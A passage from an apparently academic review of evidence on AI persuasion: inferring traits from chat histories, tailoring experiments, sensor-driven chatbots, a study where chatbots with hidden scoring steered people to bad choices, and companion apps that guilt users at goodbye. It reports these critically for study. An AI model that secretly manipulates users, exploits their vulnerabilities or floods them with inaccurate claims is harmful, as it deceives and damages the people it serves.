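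Suppose a fraudster has inferred neuroticism scores for a million people and wants to frighten the most neurotic tenth. If he picked 100,000 people at random, about 10,000 would belong to that tenth. If he picked the 100,000 with the highest inferred scores, about 22,000 would. He would still be wrong about the other 78,000, but he has little reason to care if each message costs him almost nothing.

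A legitimate advertiser gains in a similar way. Imagine two versions of an advertisement, one suited to people above average on some trait and one to people below. Say 12 per cent of people buy when the version suits them and 10 per cent when it doesn't. Sending a single version to a million people would win 110,000 customers, and using the inferred scores to choose between versions would win about 112,000. Nobody who received the advertisement could notice the difference, but 2,000 extra sales may easily pay for the software. (The example assumes that matching a message to a trait works at all, which is a separate question.)

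Desmarais reports that the researchers in the ChatGPT personality study consider the risk small for individuals but major at large scale. That is right on average, but an anxious person whom a fraudster has correctly identified as anxious faces a serious risk, even if the fraudster has misjudged many others.

### Behaviour on a platform

Platforms also hold records of what people do. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* cites early studies that inferred personality from Facebook Likes, status updates and browsing histories. To compare such records with conversation, Zaman and Garimella asked 212 of their Indian volunteers to donate their Google and YouTube histories as well.

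Neither searches nor ChatGPT conversations gave better guesses overall. Google searches were best for guessing gender and income, YouTube searches for religion, and ChatGPT conversations for age, education and voting preference. The F1 scores for gender were high, between 0.86 and 0.90, but 174 of the 212 volunteers were men, so guessing "man" every time would score about 0.74.

Voting preference, the only attribute here that directly reflects a political belief, was among the hardest to infer, with a score of 0.52 from ChatGPT conversations and only 0.29 from lists of videos watched. This is some evidence against trevor's view that platforms can read beliefs from what people look at. It is only a partial test, because the volunteers donated lists of searches and videos without the records of pauses and scrolling speed that his argument relies on.

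### Predicting which argument will work

An operator who can predict which message will persuade a target may not need to know the target's personality. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to make such predictions using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The deltas show which comments succeeded, and the poster's earlier Reddit posts and comments provide material for a profile.

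Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the post and writes a search query about something the post does not reveal but that might affect the author's response. For a post on healthcare policy, it might ask whether the author puts individual autonomy above collective benefit.
2. The system retrieves the entries in the author's history that best match the query.
3. A second model condenses them into a short profile.
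4. A third model reads the post, a comment and the profile, and predicts whether the comment earned a delta.

Park and colleagues generated many profiles for each author and trained the second model to prefer those that led to correct predictions, without specifying what a good profile looks like.

With Llama 3.3 making the predictions, the profiles raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47. A profile limited to demographic facts, built from the same retrieved entries, reached only 0.38. But F1 depends partly on how readily a model answers "yes". AUC avoids this problem by measuring how often the model ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Llama 3.3's AUC rose only from 0.65 to 0.68. With GPT-4o mini, F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.28 and AUC fell slightly. Much of Llama 3.3's F1 gain therefore probably came from a change in how readily it answered "yes", and less of it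 from a better understanding of the author.

The least useful entries in an author's history were more likely than the most useful ones to be on the same topic as the post. Notes on how the author reasons were associated with better predictions for some political posts and worse predictions for some moral posts. No kind of information helped everywhere, which suggests that searching for what matters to a particular argument is more useful than compiling a general profile. However, the system only predicted how people had responded to comments written by others. It did not write its own arguments, so the results do not show that it could change anyone's mind.

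### Moods, faces and voices

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow a person's state of mind from day to day. For two weeks or more, 108 adults recorded a daily one-minute video about the day's most significant event. Six models read the transcripts and rated signs of psychological problems such as anxiety and low mood, withdrawal from others, and impulsiveness.

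The average of the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with people's own reports for who had more problems in general, and 0.28 for whether someone was doing better or worse than usual that day. Both figures were highest for negative emotions such as anxiety, at 0.61 and 0.43. A system can therefore get some idea of a person's bad days from about 120 words. But the researchers had asked people to describe how they felt, which users rarely do when they want help with a practical task.

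The transcripts left out tone of voice and facial expression. A voice assistant could also pick up pitch, pace and hesitation, a camera could record expressions, and a watch could measure heart rate. Researchers have long disputed whether these signals reveal emotion. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues argued that facial expressions are a poor guide to what people feel. People do not reliably scowl when angry, they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, and researchers have not studied closely enough how expressions vary with culture and situation. Heart rate is also ambiguous, because it can rise from fear, excitement or climbing stairs.

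Many emotion-recognition systems learn from clips that actors performed or that strangers labelled, so a high accuracy score may show only that the software agrees with the labellers. A 2021 study by Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse millions of online videos and found that particular expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not random, but a video of a wedding does not show what a smiling guest felt, so Barrett's objection to reading one person's emotion from one expression still looks sound.

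Software's mistakes in identifying emotions protect people less than one might hope, because an operator can exploit a signal without knowing which emotion lies behind it. Suppose a shopping assistant records how customers speak and what they buy, and the data show that those who talk slowly and pause often are more likely to accept an extended warranty if offered one straight away. These customers may be sad, tired or distracted, but the operator does not need to know which. The operator needs only a stable link between the signal and the response, and enough sales to detect it. Such links can be weak, and one found among young Americans may fail among elderly Germans. Researchers have to test whether the links are strong enough to matter by measuring behaviour, because an experiment showing that software mislabels emotions does not answer that question.

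### What memory adds

Older chatbots kept nothing between conversations, so an operator who wanted a profile of a user had to assemble it from the logs. An assistant with long-term memory carries information from one conversation to the next. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jake Teeny regards chat histories as a new source of data for persuasion because people often write to chatbots as they would to a confidant.

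Some of the personal information that memory stores is available early in a user's history. When Llama 3.3 correctly guessed a user's country or gender, it typically needed no more than the first 5 per cent of their history. For age, it typically needed 70 per cent. People also keep disclosing things throughout their history. Zaman and Garimella found that the first half contained on average 52 per cent of the flagged messages.

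Memory also lets a system connect remarks that mean little separately. A man may mention in March that he has stopped sleeping, in May that he is dipping into his savings, and in June that he hasn't told his wife. Nobody who saw only one of these conversations would know how vulnerable he is. A system with a record of his ordinary conversations can detect when he sounds worse than usual. If it also records which suggestions he accepted, it can learn what persuades him without first inferring whether he is agreeable or neurotic.

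None of this requires specialised software. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), researchers gave a language model a user's side of his ChatGPT history and asked for a psychological description of at most 20 lines, based on what he talked about, what he left out and how he expressed himself. The method of Park and colleagues also takes little computing, because it retrieves only the entries relevant to the current argument. Each prediction uses between a thirteenth and a sixth of the computing needed to summarise the whole history afresh.

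A long memory can also preserve mistakes. If an assistant wrongly concludes that a user is a young man, or records a question asked on a sister's behalf as the user's own, the error may affect its replies for months. Its record of the user's feelings will also soon be out of date, but the operator can correct this more easily than an advertiser could, because the assistant can ask how the user has been.

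## Whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive

A profile is useful to a manipulator only if matching a message to it makes the target more likely to agree or act. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* repeats the usual argument for tailoring, that people find a message more relevant when it fits their personality, motives or identity. But tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages, and researchers dispute how often they do, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). If the same argument works best on both an anxious pensioner and a confident student, a manipulator gains nothing by telling them apart. Experiments with language models have produced conflicting results.

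### Experiments that favour tailoring

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements from short instructions. One pair had an advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants filled in a personality questionnaire and marked which advertisement they preferred, and how strongly. In the larger of two experiments, with 471 people, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average (more extraverted than about 84 per cent of people) leaned towards the extravert's advertisement by 0.29 of a standard deviation. The figures for conscientiousness and openness were 0.20 and 0.16. Agreeableness made no difference in either experiment.

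Participants still had these preferences when the researchers told them that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities, so this kind of tailoring doesn't seem to depend on secrecy. The iPhone experiments left out neuroticism because advertisements written for calm people also appeal to anxious ones. They therefore provide no evidence about the frightening messages to neurotic people that El-Sayed and colleagues worry about.

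*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar pattern in politics. The researchers chose ten political advertisements that had appeared on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to estimate how strongly each would appeal to people high in openness. Two groups of participants, first 440 people and then 804, rated the advertisements as more persuasive when the model's estimate was close to their own openness score.

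Both sets of results concern what people think of a message, and a voter can call an advertisement persuasive without changing his vote. The iPhone experiments also compared a matching advertisement with a mismatched one, whereas an operator deciding whether to buy profiles needs to compare a matching advertisement with a generic one. If a matching advertisement were two points more effective than a generic one, and a mismatched advertisement were one point less effective, the experiments would find a three-point difference. An operator who replaced generic advertisements with perfectly matched ones would gain only two points.

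Salvi and colleagues compared tailored and untailored persuasion in conversation. They paired 900 people with either a live human or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and told each participant which side to argue. Half of the opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

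The baseline was debates between two people without these facts. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than this baseline when GPT-4 had the facts and 22 per cent higher when it did not, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. These figures imply that the six demographic facts raised GPT-4's odds by about half. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

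That is a large gain from very little information, but there are several reasons to doubt its size. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without the facts rests on 300 debates and had a p-value of 0.04. If the facts made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 25 such experiments. The advantage over human debaters was not reliable on the topics people felt most strongly about. Salvi and colleagues also found little difference in style between the arguments GPT-4 wrote with the facts and those it wrote without them, so it is unclear how GPT-4 used the facts. Participants in every other condition tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue. GPT-4 with personal data may have succeeded partly by preventing this, which would matter less in a conversation where nobody has to defend an assigned position.

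*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements by language models with advertisements by human experts. When both wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, 400 participants chose the AI's version 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than a tie. In a second experiment, both used appeals meant for everyone, such as an expert's endorsement or a product's popularity, and 800 participants chose the AI's version 59 per cent of the time. Both figures compare AI with human writers, not tailored advertisements with untailored ones, so the higher second figure does not show that AI is more persuasive without tailoring.

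*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It also leaves open whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive, because only one of its twelve comparisons involved personalisation, and that one came from the GPT-4 debates.

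### The largest test found a small gain

The strongest evidence against a large benefit from tailoring is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study of 19 language models mentioned earlier. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then discussed it for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position.

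The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's rating and written explanation before the conversation started. In the second, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and political knowledge. In the third, they gave the same information to a separate model that chose between possible replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which a typical conversation moved people.

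Other changes to the models mattered more:

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to a profile | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

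The persuasion training in the table used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Training a chatbot to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations instead made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial phase.

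The researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions at random. One set told the model to appeal to the participant's core moral values, and another told it to draw out the participant's views and listen before arguing. Both approaches try to fit the argument to the person, and both did worse than the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence did best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction.

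An operator can get most of this effect without a large commercial model. Persuasion training raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about six points to nine, roughly level with OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small extremist group could therefore probably build a persuasive model without knowing anything about its targets.

Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of human professionals. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were rated accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, however, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the same comparison showed a fall from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment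 and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22 checkable claims, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model that tries to produce as many facts as possible probably just makes more mistakes.

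### AI against debaters and canvassers

If models persuade by supplying a lot of information quickly, they should beat even very skilled people, who cannot type that fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal before and after a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes. Their partner was either a human or a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

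The researchers pitted the AI against skilled people with incentives to win. They first held a tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to change people's minds, and invited about the top tenth to face the AI. They then recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

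| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within the second experiment, so it is not exactly comparable with the other leads.)

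For the coaching, 43 debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person. They could also ask what the AI would have said instead at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their average effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

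The researchers also estimated how persuasive each human was, counting the coached debaters twice, and none of the 318 estimates was reliably above the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers paid 18 canvassers £140 an hour. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

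The sums in this experiment were tiny, and the money was a bonus that participants had just received. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, and they might do better in person. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that AI can change more than the answers people give in surveys.

### Why the results point to the quantity of information

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI with limits on its message length and speed. Before coaching, the debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restricted version wrote messages of about the debaters' length and waited about as long before sending them. These limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin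 of error of about 1.7 either way.

Conversations with the restricted and unrestricted AIs lasted about the same number of turns, so length does not explain why the unrestricted AI was more persuasive. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. The restrictions had their largest effect on how participants rated the information they received. Ratings for the strength of the arguments and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by six or seven. Participants thought the restricted AI seemed more human.

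Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the researchers found that the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, listening or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

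This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but not proof. The restrictions changed length and speed together, and people who receive long messages quickly also have less time to think of objections. The number of claims also cannot be the whole explanation, because the debaters matched a restricted AI that made 12 claims per conversation, while the reported increase after coaching implies that they still made fewer than five. In the donation experiment, the researchers did not restrict the AI, so its success there may have had other causes. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques they were asked about, with the largest gap for helping them make a concrete plan to give.

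Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim may add a little. People may also treat a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Finally, a persuader who makes 37 claims may be more likely to include one that matters to the listener. If the last explanation is right, making many claims is an easy substitute for profiling the listener. A campaigner who does not know whether a voter cares about cost, fairness or safety can have the AI cover all three.

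This might also help explain the GPT-4 debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose which arguments to make. Knowing something about the other person should help more under that limit. None of these experiments tested this by giving profiles to AIs with and without a length limit and comparing how much more persuasive each became.

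Persuading people with information can still be manipulation. The definition used here includes influence that does not give people reasons they can inspect, and nobody can properly inspect 37 claims in 14 minutes. In these experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of mind as accurate ones. If people treat the number of arguments as proof, a system that makes many claims is exploiting a mental shortcut, and it can do so without a profile of the person.

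### What an imperfect profile is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how a real benefit from tailoring can look small. Suppose a profile is right with probability p. A message that matches the target is g points more effective than a generic message, and one that does not match is l points less effective. The average gain from tailoring is then:

pg − (1 − p)l

As an illustration with invented numbers, assume that a match adds two points and a mismatch subtracts one. If the profile is right 70 per cent of the time, the average gain is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1, or 1.1 points. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, the gain falls to 0.8 points. A correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual trait scores allows about 60 per cent accuracy in judging whether someone is above or below average on a trait.

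The result depends heavily on the quality of the generic message. Suppose the operator makes the generic message one point more effective for everyone. A matched message is now only one point better than the generic one, and a mismatched one is two points worse. With a profile that is right 70 per cent of the time, the average gain from tailoring drops from 1.1 points to 0.1.

Even the original gain of 1.1 points is only partly due to the profile. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, and the operator assigns the two tailored messages by tossing a coin. Half of the messages match, and the average gain over the generic message is still 0.5 points, because a match adds more than a mismatch takes away. This half point comes from having better messages, so the profile itself adds the remaining 0.6. The fairest control group therefore receives messages tailored to someone else.

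Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ψ-Bench*, included such a comparison, though with simulated people. A language model played clients with detailed personalities in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests such as asking for a lift to the airport. Other models tried to influence these clients, and an AI judge scored the effect from 1 to 9. Across ten models, access to the client's true profile raised the score by 18 per cent on average. For two of the models, the researchers also tried a profile inferred from the conversation and a profile that belonged to someone quite different:

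| Persuader | No profile | True profile | Inferred profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.47 | 5.30 | 5.05 | 4.56 |

These scores give rough values for the formula. For Qwen, the true profile raised the score by 0.75 and a wrong one lowered it by 0.31, so using a profile would help on average if it was right more than about 30 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's score rose slightly even with the wrong profile, possibly because the models also had to plan their approach when they received a profile. The wrong profile did more harm on everyday requests, where it lowered Qwen's score by 1.10 while the true one raised it by 0.97, so there the profile would have to be right more than half the time. The inferred profile gave Qwen about a quarter of the benefit of the true one, and DeepSeek about 70 per cent.

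The sizes of these effects are not very reliable. The simulated clients were told to behave according to their profiles, so a persuader who had read the profile was bound to have an advantage. Real people are less consistent. The researchers checked their simulation against human participants, but with only five people and 50 conversations, and the correlation between the scores for real and simulated clients was about 0.45.

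### Why the experiments disagree

Weak profiles do not explain the small gain of 0.43 points well. Participants in those experiments described their own views and characteristics, so the models did not have to guess. GPT-4 had only six demographic facts in the debates and appeared to benefit much more. The information may still have been the wrong kind. Someone's age and party reveal little about what frightens them or whom they trust. Park and colleagues found that details chosen for a particular argument predicted a change of mind better than a general demographic profile did.

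A better explanation is that the models in the untailored conversations also adapted to the participants. People who discuss politics with a chatbot usually tell it what they think, and it can respond to that without a profile. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) tested how three older models replied to posts from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Park and colleagues used. The models had no information about the posters beyond the posts, but their replies tended to match the kind of language the poster had used, and nearly all expressed trust in the poster with phrases like the one in the paper's title. So the largest test may mostly have compared models that had a participant's views at the start with models that received them a few minutes later. It measured the benefit of tailoring in advance, and adaptation during the conversation may have made both groups of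 models more persuasive.

The persuasion training is weak evidence that adaptation matters. It made the open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive, but they produced only about one extra claim per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the different sets of instructions, each extra claim went with an increase of only 0.3 points, so the extra claim would explain only a small part of the improvement. The second model chose each reply based on the conversation so far, so it may have learned to select replies that suited the person. It may also have learned to select replies that were more persuasive to people in general, and the published results cannot separate these possibilities.

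The effect of tailoring probably also depends on how strong the untailored message is. The iPhone advertisements came from GPT-3 and the debates from GPT-4, both much weaker than current models. The large test included stronger models, and many of its conversations used instructions that already worked well. As the arithmetic shows, a profile adds less to a message that is already strong. Meguellati and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that fits this explanation, in which GPT-3's personalised messages did only modestly better than a well-written generic one.

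Sampling error may account for some of the remaining conflict. A small experiment that reaches statistical significance often exaggerates the true effect, because small samples usually reach significance only when the estimated effect is large. The large test had many times as many participants as the GPT-4 debates, and its margin of error for tailoring was only about 0.2 points, so its estimate is more trustworthy for political arguments between strangers. Tailoring from a profile helps a little, but an operator would usually gain more by improving the model or its instructions. A fraction of a point may still matter to a campaign that can reach millions of people almost for free.

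The answer may be different for the widower with the companion app. A system can offer dozens of relevant facts on a policy question, but far fewer about why he should renew his subscription, so what it knows about his grief may matter much more. These experiments also lasted only minutes, and a longer relationship could change the result in either direction. A profile might lose its value within minutes as an untailored system catches up, or gain value over months as the system learns things no questionnaire would have asked about.

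## Whether emotion, bias and attachment can be exploited

In the political experiments, AI persuaded people mainly by giving them many reasons. The message to the grieving widower contains hardly any. If it works, it is because it reaches him late at night when he feels low, because people hate losing things, and because he has grown fond of the app. These influences require different amounts of information about him. An operator can send a warning about loss to a million strangers, but timing a message for when the widower feels lowest requires some knowledge of his mood.

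### Responding to a person's state

In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it secretly receives signals from a person's body. At Adelaide University, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person picked four topics on which they held a clear opinion, such as education or the cost of living, and discussed each one aloud for six to eight minutes. GPT-4 Turbo argued the opposite side, in at most two sentences at a time. In two of the four conversations, it also received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each exchange. It had instructions to infer the person's state from these figures, choose its tone accordingly, and never mention the signals.

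In the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot might be receiving this information. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points. After the experimenter told them about the sensing, the difference in the remaining two conversations was 0.33 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53 per cent) and in 12 of 46 without them (26 per cent).

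These are large effects, but 24 people is a very small sample, and the true difference in ratings could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 2.2 points. The experimenter always told participants about the sensing at the halfway point, so the later ratings may have dropped because people knew about it or because they were tired of arguing. The chatbot that received the signals also had extra instructions to think about the person's state, which might have made it more persuasive even if the signals had been random.

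A preliminary test partly answers this last objection by showing that the signals changed what the chatbot wrote. Four judges looked for signs that the chatbot had adapted its replies to the speaker's emotions. They found such signs in 251 of 252 judgements when it had both the signals and an instruction to use them, but in 38 of 252 when it had the instruction alone. To find out whether the signals' accuracy matters, an experimenter would need to give the chatbot someone else's heart rate and see whether it persuaded people just as well.

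In the transcripts, about 68 per cent of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had live signals from the person wearing the headset, compared with 92 per cent when it did not. A chatbot that asks less and asserts more may sound more convincing to almost anyone, and an operator could produce that style with a single line of instructions. Wei and colleagues do not claim that the chatbot recognised emotions correctly. Their experiment is weak evidence that live signals help a persuader, and it does not show whether the chatbot exploited anything particular to the wearer.

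An operator may not need a headset, because people in distress often describe it in words. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have roughly 300,000 that showed such signs. The ratings suggest that a system could find many vulnerable people by reading what they type, though they do not suggest that anyone was taking advantage of these users.

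### Steering people towards a bad choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots an explicit incentive to harm the people they were advising. The 233 participants imagined themselves in three situations, each with four options. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

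Each situation had one clearly best option. In the shopping tasks, one bad option was a bargain that might not exist, and another had needless features that broke the budget. A third was cheap at first but required a subscription that eventually cost more than the buyer could afford, which exploited the common habit of noticing today's price and neglecting later ones. In the emotional tasks, the best option was to take practical steps, and the bad ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

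Participants rated the options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral chatbot was instructed to help the user. A manipulative chatbot had a secret scoring system, which gave it 100 points if the participant chose one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one. It was also instructed to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before each reply. A third chatbot had the same goal and instructions as the manipulative one, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

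The table shows how often participants changed their preference, as a percentage of decisions:

| Change of preference | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: to a bad option | 28 | 61 | 60 |
| Shopping: to the best option | 32 | 5 | 4 |
| Emotional: to a bad option | 13 | 42 | 42 |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28 | 12 | 13 |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for shifts to a bad option when shopping, 36 per cent with the neutral chatbot and 62 per cent with the manipulative one. The gap is large either way.)

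The list of tactics made no reliable difference, which fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that a model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its influence. Sabour and colleagues go too far in concluding that a hidden objective is enough to steer people, because even the chatbot without the list was instructed to consider the participant's vulnerabilities. A fair test would need a chatbot given only the scoring system. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the tactics, because only about 39 people took part in each combination of chatbot and type of decision.

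The chatbot with the list relied most on being pleasant, a tactic the researchers call pleasure induction. This appeared in 30 per cent of its replies about shopping and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems, while guilt trips appeared in only 2 and 5 per cent. Most participants found both manipulative chatbots helpful. When the researchers asked shoppers for general comments, 13 per cent of those who had used the manipulative chatbot without the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 per cent of those whose chatbot had the list. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

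All three chatbots, including the neutral one, had the participant's scores on a short personality test, so the experiment cannot show whether the scores helped the manipulative ones. Participants with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to move to a bad purchase, but the apparent effects of unemployment and of trust in AI were weak enough to be due to chance. The simplest explanation of the results is that people tend to follow a friendly adviser who seems to know the subject, even one without a profile of them.

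The decisions were also hypothetical. Nobody spent money or had to live with the result of a quarrel, and the products had no brand names, so participants could not look up reviews or draw on experience. People would probably be harder to mislead about a real purchase. But the researchers excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition, and some of those people may be easier to exploit than the average participant.

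### Guilt and curiosity at the end of a conversation

Companion apps are a real example of pressure applied at a particular moment. People often say goodbye to chatbots, as they would to a person, so the app can detect when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

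They then tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. PolyBuzz and Talkie used emotional pressure in 59 and 57 per cent of their replies, Replika in 31 per cent, Character.ai in about 27 per cent and Chai in about 14 per cent. The average for these five was 37 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used emotional pressure. This suggests that giving a chatbot a friendly personality does not inevitably lead to such replies.

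Many of the AI companions' replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer alone. Others hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, or described the companion physically holding the user back. These replies cannot have depended on a profile built over months, because every conversation began with a new account or a fresh chat.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

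| Jessie's reply | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Inclined to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Each manipulative reply kept people longer than the ordinary farewell. People who were promised one more thing mostly stayed out of curiosity. After the other replies, some wrote back out of anger, often briefly. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it, so some of the extra messages were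 courteous attempts to leave.

The experiment probably exaggerates the role of emotional pressure. The manipulative replies all invited an answer, while "Goodbye and take care" closed the conversation. A harmless question about the user's evening plans might also have kept people for a minute, but no group received one. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, rather than because they needed to leave.

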